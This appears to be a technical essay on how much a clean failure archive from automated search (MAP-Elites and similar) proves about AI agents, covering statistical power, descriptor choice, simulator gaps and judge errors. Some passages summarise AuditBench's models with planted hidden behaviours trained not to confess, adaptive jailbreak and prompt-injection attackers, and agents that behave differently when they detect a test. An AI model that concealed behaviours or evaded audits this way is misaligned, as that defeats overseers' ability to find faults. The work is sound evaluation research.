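A developer with a clean archive could follow the same procedure. She would make faulty versions of her agent, confirm by some other means that each one misbehaves, and run the same search on them with the same budget, descriptors and scoring. The share of planted failures that the search finds is an estimate of its power. An older version with a known fault is easier to obtain, but if the same search originally found that fault, it is bound to do well on that version.

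Running the search on a comparison agent can show that it is able to find failures, even if nobody has planted any. In the robot arm's obstacle experiment, the rival program collided many times, which shows that the search could produce collisions. But an erratic user can push that program's arm into the obstacle, so the result is much weaker evidence that the search could find collisions caused by something else, such as a fault in the arm's own planning.

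The search on GPT-5-Mini had seven comparison models and found failures in all of them. If they were a random sample of unsafe models, this result would put the search's power above 65%, with 95% confidence. But all seven failed in many cells, so the result does not show that the search would detect a model that fails in only one or two.

### Detection rates from planted behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, measured how often unwanted behaviours planted in language models were detected. They planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or being secretly loyal to a country, in each of 56 models and trained the models not to admit it. They also checked that each model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original model without this training. Another language model, acting as investigator, then questioned each model and made ten guesses at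 the planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. They did 16 runs for each model with each set of tools.

With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, in which a helper model wrote many varied prompts for the target to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0%. Averages conceal large differences between behaviours:

| Planted behaviour | Chat alone | With transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor |
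|---|---|---|
| Concern for animal welfare | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 |
| Deferring to the user | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 |
| All 14 behaviours | 35.5% | 30.9% |

Petri's transcripts made the investigator slightly worse overall but more than doubled its success on deference, which tends to show only over several rounds of conversation. Success also depended on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs when the target had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The gain over chat was modest when the target had learned from example conversations, and it largely disappeared if the target had also undergone the stronger of two kinds of training against confession.

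Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools which produced good evidence when tested alone often failed to help the investigator, because it used them too little, could not pick out the useful evidence, or drew the wrong conclusion. A developer should therefore measure the power of the complete search, including the judge, rather than the power of each part. The rates in AuditBench do not carry over directly to a failure archive, since a search can provoke a bad reply without anyone identifying the behaviour behind it. They are still a reason not to assume that a search has high power without measuring it.

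### From power to the chance of a remaining failure

Suppose a developer plants 20 failures and the search finds all of them. This has probability *π*<sup>20</sup> if the true power is *π*, so the usual 5% cut-off leaves

$$\pi \ge 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.86$$

Now let *h* be the probability, before the search, that the agent has a failure of the planted kind. If the search never reports a failure that isn't there, the probability after a clean result is

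$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{h(1-\pi)}{h(1-\pi) + (1-h)}$$

If the odds that a failure exists were even before the search, and the search has a power of 86%, the probability that one exists after the search finds nothing is about 12%. The table gives other cases, each using the lowest power consistent with its result at 95% confidence.

| Planted failures found | Power at least | Chance left if 10% before | If 50% before | If 90% before |
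|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 30% | 7% | 41% | 86% |
| 18 of 20 | 72% | 3% | 22% | 72% |
| 20 of 20 | 86% | 1.5% | 12% | 56% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% | 0.5% | 5% | 31% |

The 12% figure is cautious because it treats the lower limit on power as the actual power. If all values of *π* were equally likely beforehand, 20 finds out of 20 would give an average power of 95%, and the chance of a remaining failure would be about 4%. But with the 58% detection rate of AuditBench's best tool, a clean result would only lower the chance of a failure from 50% to 30%.

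These numbers apply only to failures like the planted ones. A search may find twenty large, obvious faults and still have almost no chance of finding one that needs three rare conditions at once. The planted set should therefore include small and awkward failures, and someone other than the designer of the search should choose them before the search runs. Otherwise the developer can tune the search until it finds everything on her own list. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of their 56 models, leaving 44 on which they had not tuned them. Even a well-chosen set contains only failures that somebody thought of, whereas a failure archive is appealing because it can reveal failures that nobody expected.

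### Repeating the search and changing the method

A search can miss a failure by chance, and repeating the search shows how often that happens. With the F-16 starting at 2,338.4 feet, Part-X found a crash in only 4 of its 50 searches, which suggests a power of about 8% for one search. A single search would therefore usually find no crash, even though the aircraft could hit the ground. At that power, it would take 36 independent searches to have a 95% chance of finding at least one crash.

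A developer can do this calculation only if at least one search finds the failure. Repeating the search with new random seeds, even fifty times, won't find a failure that the search cannot produce, such as one that needs nine control points when the search has eight.

An unrelated search method can find failures that the original search misses, and on a system with known failures it can also measure the original search's power. Suppose a second method finds 20 failing cells in an older version of an agent, and the original search finds 12 of them. The original search then has a power of about 60% for failures like those 20. If both methods favour the same easy failures, the overlap will make this estimate too high, so the methods need to differ in more than their random seeds, as gradient-based GCG and MAP-Elites do.

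*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), the red-team study of three Anthropic models mentioned earlier, found few failures in the model Fable 5 with one search and many more with another. The first search applied six fixed disguises to each of 7,826 harmful requests. Only 17 of the 46,956 attempts produced a confirmed harmful reply, a rate of 0.04%, and the usual statistics would put the upper limit on this rate at about 0.05%. But when an attacking model could revise its prompts after seeing Fable 5's replies, it succeeded on 393 of the same 7,826 requests, or 5.02%, usually after only one or two revisions. The fixed disguises can have succeeded on at most 17 requests, so the adaptive search succeeded on at least 23 times as many. The 0.05% limit was correct for more attempts of the same kind, but not for an attacker who can adapt to the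 replies.

OpenAI's results with a trained attacker suggest that human testing can also miss many failures. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained an attacking model against a varied population of defending models, on a scale comparable to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs after pretraining. They tested it on prompt-injection scenarios from a 2025 competition in which people had attacked the models. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human testers when it had to submit a single attack, and did better when it could query the target first. GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than either the human testers or GPT-5.5. Wallace and colleagues also report working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. So an agent may still be vulnerable in a scenario that human testers recorded as a pass. OpenAI is reporting on its own attacker, but the results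 run against its commercial interest in presenting the earlier models as robust.

OpenAI then trained its next model, GPT-5.6, to withstand GPT-Red, and says GPT-5.6 is its most robust model against prompt injection. That training makes GPT-Red a weaker test of GPT-5.6. If GPT-Red now finds few failures, the model may have become broadly robust, or it may have learned to resist only one attacker's usual attacks, as the agents that He and colleagues trained seem to have done. An attacker not used in the training would be a more severe test.

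## What can the choice of descriptors hide?

A search can have high power for the failures its developer planted and still produce a misleading map, because the map records only a few features of each scenario. Nikolaidis defines the descriptors as a function that takes the *n* numbers describing a scenario and returns *k* measurements, one for each axis:

$$\mathbf{m}: \mathbb{R}^n \to \mathbb{R}^k$$

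Usually *k* is much smaller than *n*. In the two-bottle experiment, for example, one axis combined the simulated hand's five sideways shifts into one number. A hand shifted 4 centimetres to the left at all five waypoints gets the same number as one that alternates between 4 centimetres left and 4 centimetres right. If the distance between the bottles is also the same, both scenarios fall in the same cell, even though the arm might reach for the wrong bottle only when the shift is constant.

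A cell therefore stands for every scenario that the function maps to it, but a pass is direct evidence only about the scenario the agent passed. It is evidence about the others only if the variables left off the axes have little effect on whether the agent passes.

### A failure that depends on the sun

Suppose a developer tests a car's automatic brakes. Each scenario varies the pedestrian's speed, the gap to the car when the pedestrian steps out, and the angle of the sun. The archive uses speed and gap as its axes, with ten intervals each, and the budget is 3,000 tests. The brakes fail in ten of the 100 cells, but only when the sun shines into the camera from a band covering 1% of the possible angles.

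If the developer draws all three variables uniformly at random, each test has a 0.1% chance of failing, and the chance of missing the fault is

$$(1 - 0.10 \times 0.01)^{3000} \approx 5\%$$

Even the runs that find the weakness will make it look smaller than it is. With about 30 tests in each cell, an average run finds a failure in fewer than three of the ten cells.

Suppose the search starts with scenarios at midday, and its mutations change the speed and the gap but hardly move the sun. It will miss the fault however large the budget. It can still fill all 100 cells with passes, so its map can look the same as one from the random search.

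A good score might still lead the search to the failure. If the car stopped slightly later as the sun approached the dangerous band, MAP-Elites would keep those scenarios as elites and could eventually reach the band, provided that its mutations moved the sun. The search found the alignment of the two bottles even though that was not an axis either. But if the camera worked perfectly until the glare blinded it, the score would not change as the sun approached the band, so it could not guide the search there.

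The obvious fix is to make sun angle a third axis. Ten intervals give 1,000 cells, and the budget allows three tests in each. If the band lies inside one interval, it covers 10% of that interval, and the ten cells that contain it get 30 tests. If the angles are drawn at random within each cell, the chance that all 30 tests miss the fault is 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or about 4%.

The extra axis is almost no improvement on random sampling, because the developer is still spreading 3,000 tests over the same space. It does help the search that ignored the sun, cutting its chance of missing the fault from 100% to 4% if it fills the new grid evenly. If that search still never moves the sun, nine-tenths of the grid stays empty and the gap is visible. Even with the new axis, the search would miss a band one-tenth as wide 74% of the time. The axis also does not help find a fault that needs a wet road, because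 road surface is still not a variable.

Real tests leave variables out in the same way. *DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) used MAP-Elites to test a neural network that steers a simulated car, and varied only the course of the road. Every road had two lanes of fixed width, plain asphalt and green grass on both sides, and the weather was always clear, so no choice of axes could have revealed a failure in fog. The four people who chose the axes were also unlikely to propose fog, because they worked from drawings of roads seen from above.

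### Cell size, axis limits and unreliable measurements

The size of the cells affects how thorough a search appears. A hundred scenarios can fill every cell of a 10 by 10 grid but at most 1% of a 100 by 100 grid. Zohdinasab (2024), in *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems*, suggests a rule of thumb of more than 25 cells, which in practice was enough to separate failures from correct behaviour. That works when the axes are related to the cause of the failures. In the sun example, no grid over speed and gap would separate failures from passes, however small its cells, because a failure and a pass can have the same speed and gap.

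Adding axes makes the grid grow exponentially. With 25 intervals per axis, two axes give 625 cells, three give 15,625 and four give 390,625. A variant called CVT-MAP-Elites avoids this by dividing the space into a fixed number of regions, but each region then covers more scenarios with each added axis.

The limits of each axis also affect how complete a map looks. DeepHyperion's grid grows whenever the search reaches a new value. For comparisons, Zohdinasab rescaled each axis to run from the lowest to the highest value that any of the tools had reached. This showed that DeepHyperion, in its tests of a handwriting classifier, had missed digits tilted strongly to the left, where a later version, DeepHyperion-CS, found many new failures. If Zohdinasab had scaled the axis to DeepHyperion's results alone, most of that region would have been off the map instead of empty, and coverage would have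 looked better. Setting the limits from random sampling would be even worse, because it rarely reaches the extremes, as the two-bottle experiment showed. It is safer to set the limits before the search, based on what could happen in use.

The scenario generator can impose a limit that the axis does not show. In the two-bottle experiment, no waypoint could shift by more than 5 centimetres. A hand that lurches 10 centimetres at one waypoint and is steady at the rest has the same total variation as one that strays about 4.5 centimetres at all five. The search could produce only the second, so a cell at that level of variation could hold a pass even though the lurch could not be tested.

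The descriptor measurements may also be unreliable. On the GPT-5-Mini map, a language model scored how indirect and how authoritative each prompt was, and the cells were 0.04 wide on both axes. If the model's scores were off by up to 0.1 in either direction, a prompt could land in any of about 25 cells. Near-copies of one prompt could then fill several cells and raise coverage without adding a new kind of test. Behavioural descriptors have a similar problem when the agent or its environment behaves randomly, because a scenario's place on the map after a single run is partly due to chance. Nikolaidis notes that evaluating such a scenario takes several runs.

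An exact formula may also fail to measure the feature it is named after. Zohdinasab and colleagues rated 630 handwritten digits by eye and compared the ratings with candidate formulas. For each feature, the best formula's correlation with the ratings was 0.90 for broken strokes, 0.67 for boldness and only 0.43 for rotation, so the rotation formula accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in rotation ratings. Some of the mismatch may come from the raters, but a developer who uses that formula to report that a classifier handles tilted digits is making a claim about digits that the formula scores as tilted.

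### Different maps of the same system

Zohdinasab and colleagues tested a digit classifier with 99.8% accuracy on a standard test set. They used DeepHyperion, which started from images of the digit 5 and altered their strokes. They ran it for an hour on each pair of axes and repeated every search 30 times.

DeepHyperion-CS is more likely to mutate elites whose earlier mutated copies were added to the grid. Zohdinasab later compared its maps with the classifier's training images. The last column of the table counts the cells in which the classifier classified every training image correctly but the search found a failure.

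| Axes | Failures found by DeepHyperion | "Safe" cells where DeepHyperion-CS found a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Broken strokes, boldness | 2,658 | 61 |
| Rotation, boldness | 7,292 | 20 |
| Rotation, broken strokes | 1,163 | 48 |

The number of failures varied by a factor of six with the choice of axes. MAP-Elites picks parents from the archive's cells, so the axes determine both which scenarios survive to be copied and how the results are displayed. Duplication probably explains some of the difference, since copies of failing elites often fail too. But the difference is much larger than the variation between repeated runs.

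The last column is direct evidence that one input can pass while others in the same cell fail. The classifier had learned from those images, though, so they were an easy test, and passes from a search for failures would be stronger evidence that a cell is safe. No choice of axes made this classifier look safe, because every pair produced more than 100 failing cells.

For the steering network, the choice of axes affected how easily anyone could explain the failures. When the axes were the number of turns and the sharpest bend, no part of the map had a high failure rate. Zohdinasab and colleagues defined a high rate as more than 80% of tests failing, with some allowance for small numbers. Yet that search found 143 failures on average, and searches with the other four pairs of axes found between 140 and 213. Two maps that included the car's average distance from the centre of its lane showed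 a clear area with a high failure rate.

Zohdinasab and colleagues suggest that behavioural descriptors may therefore be better at showing what triggers a failure. I would be cautious about that, because the tool counted leaving the lane as the failure. A car that keeps far from the centre is already close to failing, so the axis partly repeats the score. Developers also can't use the axis to identify safe roads in advance, since its value is known only after the car has driven the road.

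Zohdinasab also aimed a new search, DeepAtash-LR, at three cells in which DeepHyperion-CS had found no failures. It found averages of 4.7 and 7.2 failures per run in two of the cells, and none in the third but two nearby. The thesis describes these parts of the map as unexplored, so the result is more relevant to blank cells than to cells whose tests passed.

Comparisons of coverage also depend on the choice of descriptors. In *SETBVE*, Akbarova, Dobslaw and colleagues (2025) searched ten small programs for pairs of similar inputs that give different outputs. Their archive-based search covered 37 to 82 percentage points more of the grid than a search that maximised a single score, and it found boundaries that the other search missed. However, the grid used the same descriptors that the archive-based search was designed to cover. The researchers say the choice of descriptors depends on the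 tester's goals, since one tester may want variety in the inputs and another in the outputs.

### Can software choose the axes?

Grillotti and Cully (2021), in *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation*, argue that hand-made descriptors restrict what a search finds. If the descriptor is the final position of an object a robot pushes, the search collects many final positions, but nothing directs it to find different paths. Their algorithm, AURORA, uses an encoder, a program that compresses raw sensor data such as camera images into a few numbers. It alternates between searching with those numbers as descriptors and retraining the encoder on the solutions found so far.

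In three simulated robot tasks, AURORA performed about as well as searches with hand-made descriptors and found behaviours that were novel in more respects. *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) reports a very small loss of performance from using AURORA instead of MAP-Elites with predefined descriptors. Both studies tested searches for varied skills, so they don't measure how many failures learned descriptors would miss.

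Zohdinasab applied the idea to testing in a tool called DeepTheia. It takes a neural network's internal response to each test image and reduces it to the two directions in which the responses vary most. To judge the resulting axes, Zohdinasab calculated the impurity of each cell from the shares of its tests that failed and passed:

$$1 - (p_{\text{fail}}^2 + p_{\text{pass}}^2)$$

Impurity is 0 if all tests in the cell had the same outcome and 0.5 if half of them failed. On the digit classifier, axes learned from the classifier gave an average impurity of 0.028, compared with 0.031 to 0.083 for the three hand-made pairs. Axes from a general-purpose image network gave 0.052 and filled more cells, 346 compared with 269 to 289. So learned axes separated passes from failures about as well as those experts had chosen.

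Learned descriptors are harder to use in a safety claim because their axes have no names. In 78% of answers, people judged images from one DeepTheia cell to be more alike than images from different cells, but Zohdinasab did not ask them what the images had in common. The axes can also change during a run. When AURORA retrains its encoder, it has to empty the archive and add every solution again with new descriptor values, according to *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces* (2025). Grillotti and Cully warn that the learned space is likely to differ between two runs of the same experiment, so a developer could not compare the two archives cell by cell.

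Learned descriptors can also miss the sun's position. An encoder learns from the scenarios that the search has tried, so if the sun never moved in them, the encoder cannot learn that its position varies. Taking the axes from the agent's own network adds another risk, because an agent that cannot detect glare may produce a map that does not separate scenarios with glare from those without it.

### Known hazards and unknown ones

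The main argument for expert-chosen axes is that they connect the map to known hazards. With an axis for pedestrian speed, a developer can state the range of speeds at which the brakes passed, and a reviewer can ask whether that range is wide enough. Zohdinasab says involving experts makes the axes more meaningful and easier to understand.

Experts' lists of descriptors still have gaps. For the digit classifier, three people thought of rotation only when they met to discuss their ratings of a first batch of 30 images. They had also proposed smoothness, but it never became an axis because their ratings agreed on only 66% of the images and no formula matched those ratings.

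Critics of expert axes can reply that a developer will already have designed and tested for the hazards she knows about, so a clean archive matters most for the hazards nobody has listed. Zohdinasab acknowledges that DeepHyperion might miss failures that do not align with the selected features. Nikolaidis gives the example of a robot that puts a pot back on the stove after a person has emptied the boiling water. It works well in a study with several users, but then someone installs it in a home where the stove is far from the sink. One day the user forgets to empty the pot, and the robot hits its torque limit while reaching for the stove and drops the pot. Nikolaidis's axes for this case, the user's rationality and the distance from pot to stove, fit the accident well, but he chose them for an accident he had already imagined.

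I think the reply is right about unknown hazards, but expert axes are still the right choice for a claim about a named hazard. For other claims, the choice of axes matters less than which variables the search can change. A search that varies thirty variables and maps two of them can find a failure that depends on an unmapped variable, but not one that depends on a variable it never changes.

### How to check a choice of axes

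The easiest check is to plot the existing tests against other variables, which requires no new runs if the log records every scenario in full. Sorting the 3,000 braking tests by sun angle would show that the search had covered only midday. A single log of the robot arm's nine variables would give 36 two-way maps. Variables that never changed, such as the weather in the DeepHyperion tests, should be listed beside the map as fixed conditions.

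Plotting old tests on different axes does not undo the influence of the original axes on the search, so the developer has to run new searches with other axes and see whether any finds a failure. This can take a long time. When Zohdinasab tested the steering network with DeepHyperion-CS, each search took ten hours of simulated driving, which limited the experiment to three of the ten possible pairs of axes.

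She can also test directly whether outcomes depend on unmapped variables. Cells with both passes and failures suggest that they do, unless the agent itself behaves randomly or the cells are too coarse. But in an archive with no failures, every cell has an impurity of 0, whatever the axes, and so does any cell with a single test. On Zohdinasab's maps of photographs, about 40% of the cells held only one image. Measuring impurity on an earlier version of the agent that did fail would be more informative.

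Without such a version, the developer can use the score. She picks a cell, holds the speed and gap constant, runs the car at several sun angles and measures how much room it has left when it stops. If that margin varies as much within the cell as across the whole map, the axes are leaving out something important. A constant margin is weaker evidence that the axes are adequate, because the fault may appear only in a narrow band of angles. Ten evenly spaced angles would hit a band covering 1% of the range only about one time in ten. A hundred would be sure to hit it, but testing all 100 cells that way would take 10,000 runs, more than three times the original budget, to check a single unmapped variable.

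## What can the simulator and the scorer miss?

Testing a car's brakes at a hundred sun angles helps only if the simulated sun can blind the simulated camera. If the simulator moves the shadows but leaves out glare, the car will pass at every angle, no matter which axes the archive uses or how large the test budget is.

A simulator can produce a false failure, where the agent fails the test but would have coped in real use, or a false pass, where it passes the test but would have failed in real use. A search for failures tends to expose false failures, because it gives engineers a short list of scenarios to replay on better equipment. Fontaine and Nikolaidis blamed a few of the robot arm's collisions on lags in the simulator and reproduced other failures on a physical arm.

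A clean archive provides no list of results to check, because any of its thousands of passes could be false and nothing marks which ones. MAP-Elites also tends to move away from false passes. If the simulator makes a dangerous scenario look mild, a scenario that looks worse will replace it in its cell, and the search will stop copying it.

False passes have several sources. The simulator may have no way to express a situation, as DeepHyperion had no bad weather. Its people may be too simple. The simulated joystick user wanted the same bottle from start to finish, so no scenario contained a person who changed her mind. Simulated sensors are often cleaner than real ones, and the physics may leave out friction or delays. Even an accurate simulator can give a false pass if the outcome varies between runs and the recorded run was a lucky one. (Some language-model agents also behave differently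 when they detect a test.)

### Simulated and physical laps of the same track

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) measured how often a simulator and a physical vehicle disagree. They used a 1:16-scale car that steers by camera around an 11-metre track, and a simulator with the same track and matching camera settings. Three published neural networks drove 50 laps in each environment without leaving the road. The researchers then corrupted the camera images in 19 ways, at five levels of severity, which gave 285 pairs of a simulated and a physical lap.

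| Corruption of the image | Pairs | Passes in simulation | Passes on the physical car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 15 | 17 |
| Blur | 75 | 21 | 13 |
| Weather | 60 | 4 | 7 |
| Brightness, contrast, saturation | 45 | 18 | 7 |
| Lower resolution | 45 | 30 | 35 |
| All | 285 | 88 | 79 |

The simulated and physical totals are close, but the individual laps often disagreed. In a breakdown that counts 86 simulated passes instead of 88, the physical car left the road in 25 of those laps (29%). The simulator was much too optimistic about changes in brightness and slightly too pessimistic about low resolution, so a developer could not tell from an average error which cells of her archive to doubt.

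The simulator also overstated the effect of adversarial images, in which a calculated pattern of small changes pushes the car off course. The car failed 32 of 36 such laps in simulation and 22 on the physical track. Stocco and colleagues think that noise in real images weakens the pattern. A developer who compared only these laps would have concluded that the simulator overstates the risk of failure.

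Comparing steering angles would also have been misleading. On normal laps, the angles in the two environments were statistically indistinguishable, but the cars took different paths. Stocco and colleagues suggest that friction, battery voltage and the delay between a prediction and the wheels moving may explain this.

Their experiment doesn't isolate the simulator's effect. They trained each network separately for each environment, so some of the disagreement may come from the training. On the other hand, an empty track is easy to simulate.

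The 29% also reflects how hard the tests were. The physical car failed 206 of the 285 laps, and the simulator missed 25 of those failures, or 12%. If only 1% of laps really failed and the simulator made errors at the same rates, about 0.16% of its passes would be false. But this assumes that rare failures are as visible in the simulator as common ones. In an archive that became clean after repairs, the remaining failures are probably harder to see in the simulator, since engineers have already fixed the ones it can show.

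### Tests built from a real flight

Fitting a simulator to records from the field can make it more realistic. *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (MazraehKhatiri, 2026) does this with a tool called Surrealist. The tool takes the log of a real drone flight and adjusts the size, position and rotation of a simulated obstacle until the simulated drone follows the same path.

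In the test case, a drone had flown around a cargo container. Starting from a poorly placed obstacle, Surrealist reduced a measure of the mismatch between the real and simulated paths from 383.5 to 63.15. Identical simulator runs differed from one another by 58.5 on the same measure, so the match was about as close as the simulator allowed. The largest gap between the paths fell from 6.87 to 1.14 metres.

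The fit is good evidence about that flight, but weaker evidence about the hundreds of variations that a later search would try. The ten repetitions of the search ended with different obstacles that all produced similar flights, so an obstacle of the wrong size could be compensating for wrong physics. That compensation might fail as soon as the scenario changes.

Surrealist's second stage searches for such variations. It started from a simulated flight in which the drone safely passed a large block, then added a second obstacle and moved that obstacle to bring the drone closer to a collision. The drone's smallest clearance fell from 3.36 metres to zero, and the search uncovered a fault in the navigation program, which became hesitant and erratic.

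MazraehKhatiri also adapted the tool for ANYmal, a four-legged inspection robot. On tests that the search generated from hand-made scenarios, one experimental navigation program completed 40.3% of its missions and an improved one completed 71.2%. A simulator can rank two programs correctly even if it overstates how well both perform, but a claim that either one is safe requires the simulator to get the absolute number of failures right.

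### When the same test gives different results

In Surrealist's final drone scenario, the drone crashed in 25% of repeated runs. A search that ran the scenario once would have had a 75% chance of recording no crash, and it would need 11 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Running the elite in each of 625 cells 11 times would take 6,875 runs. A stricter definition of failure can catch such faults with fewer runs. The drone came within 1.5 metres of an obstacle in 84% of the runs, so a single run would usually have revealed a problem.

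Driving simulators have the same difficulty. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin studied two widely used open-source simulators, CARLA and MetaDrive, and found that 43.6% of benchmark scenarios were flaky, meaning that their results could change between runs. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) had already reported significant variation in CARLA between tests with the same starting conditions and sequence of events. According to *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026), the causes include physics calculations, image rendering and processes that run at the same time. The agent can also cause variation. For example, one system in that paper assigns lifts to passengers with a randomised search, so its decisions vary even in a deterministic simulator.

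A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of its tests were flaky, depending on the definition of failure, and leaves them out of its dataset. That is reasonable for training a program to select tests, but a developer who did the same before claiming that an archive has few or no failures would be deleting scenarios in which the agent sometimes fails.

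Keeping the worst result per cell causes the opposite error, because if the search runs each scenario only once, an unlucky run can make an ordinary scenario the elite. Rerunning the elites corrects this, but it doesn't recover a dangerous scenario that the search discarded after one lucky run.

### Giving each region a probability of failure

If outcomes vary, it makes little sense to label a region simply safe or unsafe. Sharifi, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search*, define a region by the share of its inputs that lead to a safety violation. A region is "5%-unsafe" if that share is above 5%. To estimate the share around a given input, their method, MLCSHE, counts the violations among all the tests within a fixed distance of it and calculates a Wilson interval, a standard 95% range for a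 proportion. With no violations in *n* tests, the upper end of the interval is

$$U = \frac{z^2}{n + z^2}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

For a cell with 24 passes, this gives a range from 0 to 13.8%. If one of the 24 tests had failed, the range would be 0.7% to 20.2%. A map would give these two cells opposite colours, although their ranges overlap heavily.

MLCSHE looks for inputs near the boundary where the share of violations crosses a chosen threshold, *p*<sub>th</sub>. It gives each input a fitness, which it tries to make as small as possible:

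$$\text{fitness} = \frac{\max(|U - p_{th}|,\ |L - p_{th}|)}{\max(p_{th},\ 1 - p_{th})}$$

Here *L* and *U* are the ends of the interval. The fitness is small only if enough nearby tests make the interval narrow and the whole interval lies close to the threshold.

Sharifi and colleagues tried this on Pylot, an open-source driving program, in the CARLA simulator. Each test combined a road scenario with a made-up sequence of reports from the car's obstacle detector, 29 numbers in all. MLCSHE evolves the scenarios and the detector reports as two separate populations and pairs them for testing. A violation occurred when the car came within 1.5 metres of the vehicle in front, and the threshold was 10%. Each method had 1,300 simulations, and the table shows the average number of distinct boundary inputs over ten repetitions. The second column follows from the formula.

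| Largest fitness allowed | The interval must lie within | Random search | Genetic algorithm | MLCSHE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.1–10.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 7.3–12.7% | 0 | 12.0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 5.5–14.5% | 0 | 37.2 | 39.6 |
| 0.10 | 1–19% | 0.5 | 66.7 | 166.8 |

MLCSHE was clearly best at the loosest of these settings, where the share of violations around a "boundary" input can be anywhere from 1% to 19%. No method met the strictest setting, which would take roughly 4,300 tests around a single input, more than three times the whole budget. Random search did badly, probably because it had 29 numbers to vary and its tests seldom landed near one another. For the same reason, a random search that finds no failures in a large space supports hardly any claim about a particular region.

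Two features limit what MLCSHE can add to a safety claim about Pylot. It may test Pylot with detector reports that Pylot's own detector would never produce, because Sharifi and colleagues wanted boundaries that a safety monitor could use with any detector. The interval also assumes independent tests, which an adaptive search does not provide.

### What the scorer leaves out

The scorer determines which behaviour counts as a failure. Pylot's scenarios included pedestrians, but the only rule concerned distance from the vehicle in front, so a car that hit a pedestrian would have passed. This doesn't matter for finding the boundary of one hazard. But if a developer reported the same runs as an archive with no failures, the archive would show only that the car had kept its distance from the vehicle in front.

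A Stanford AI Lab blog post on safety validation calls a complete set of realistic safety requirements necessary for safety. Its example is a model that turns common-sense driving rules, such as not rear-ending anyone and not taking the right of way, into formal ones. Such rules are easier to write down for cars than for general assistants, but even a robot's list can easily be too short. A scorer that checked only for collisions would pass a robot that froze in a doorway. ANYmal's tests record time-outs and emergency stops as well as successes.

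The developer can apply a new rule to old tests if the log contains the full runs. But the original search did not look for violations of that rule, so finding none in the log would be weaker evidence than finding none in a new search that did.

Scores can also depend on the simulator. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) describes running the same driver-assistance tests in two industrial simulators, one strong on physics and the other on sensors. One of three scoring functions gave quite different values in the two simulators. The paper suggests that scores would be more consistent if they did not rely on sensors that vary between simulators.

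### A judge that misses one failure in five

For language models, the scorer is often another language model, which makes mistakes. Suppose a judge misses 20% of harmful replies and finds none among 15,000 independent ones. If the misses are random, they make little difference. The judge flags a reply with probability 0.8*p* instead of *p*, so the rule of three becomes

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{0.8\,n} = \frac{3.75}{n}$$

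and the upper limit rises from 0.02% to 0.025%. If there were two harmful replies, the judge would miss both only 4% of the time.

Now suppose that the judge catches every violent threat but never recognises advice on committing fraud, and that fraud made up a fifth of the harmful replies used to measure its accuracy. Its miss rate is again 20%, but the absence of flagged replies is no evidence about fraud. If 3,000 of the 15,000 prompts asked for help with fraud, the model could have complied with all of them without the judge flagging any.

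The difference between random errors and blind spots matters more when a search generates the test cases. Once MAP-Elites reaches a failure, it makes many similar copies, so a judge with random errors will soon flag one, while a judge with a blind spot will miss them all. The toxicity classifier that Munshi and colleagues tried, for example, missed harmful content written in a neutral tone. A miss rate is therefore useful only if the developer reports it separately for each kind of harm.

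Combining several judges' verdicts can lower or raise the share of harmful replies missed. The red-team study of three Anthropic models counted a reply as harmful only if at least four of five judges flagged it. If each judge independently caught 80% of harmful replies, this rule would miss 26% of them, whereas counting every reply that any judge flagged would miss 0.03%. Requiring agreement makes sense for a study that reports failures, because it removes false alarms. For a claim that there are no failures, it is safer to have people read every reply that any judge flagged.

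A count of exactly zero also limits how often the judge could have raised false alarms. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 1,000 would have raised about 15 flags in 15,000 replies. False alarms may be rare because the agent's refusals were easy to recognize, or because the judge sets such a high bar for harm that it also misses real cases.

To tell which, people have to read replies that the judge passed. The elites are a sensible place to start because there is at most one per cell, but they were selected by the judge's scores, so a reply that it badly misjudged may not be among them. A random sample from the log avoids this problem. The readers can be wrong too. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* notes that experts' verdicts on driving tests depend on their experience and may be subjective.

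### What can replays, second simulators and error bounds add?

The most direct check is to replay simulated passes in the real world. If 29% of passes were false, as with the small car, ten random replays would reveal at least one false pass 97% of the time. Showing that a simulator is good takes many more replays. To show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of passes are false, 299 random replays would all have to pass.

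Suppose a developer draws 15,000 scenarios from real use, the agent passes them all in simulation, and it also passes 299 randomly chosen replays in the real setting. The simulated passes alone would give an upper limit of 0.02% on the failure rate, but the limit for real use is about 1%, which the 299 real tests would have given without any simulation. The simulated runs can still help the developer find faults to repair and choose which passes to replay.

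Stocco and colleagues tested a way to choose among simulated passes. They measured how much each network's steering predictions varied when parts of the network were randomly switched off, and selected the passes with above-median variation. These 42 laps included 21 of the 25 that failed on the physical car, whereas a random 42 would have included about 12. They report 5% missed failures, but that is a share of all simulated passes, and the four missed laps were 16% of the real failures.

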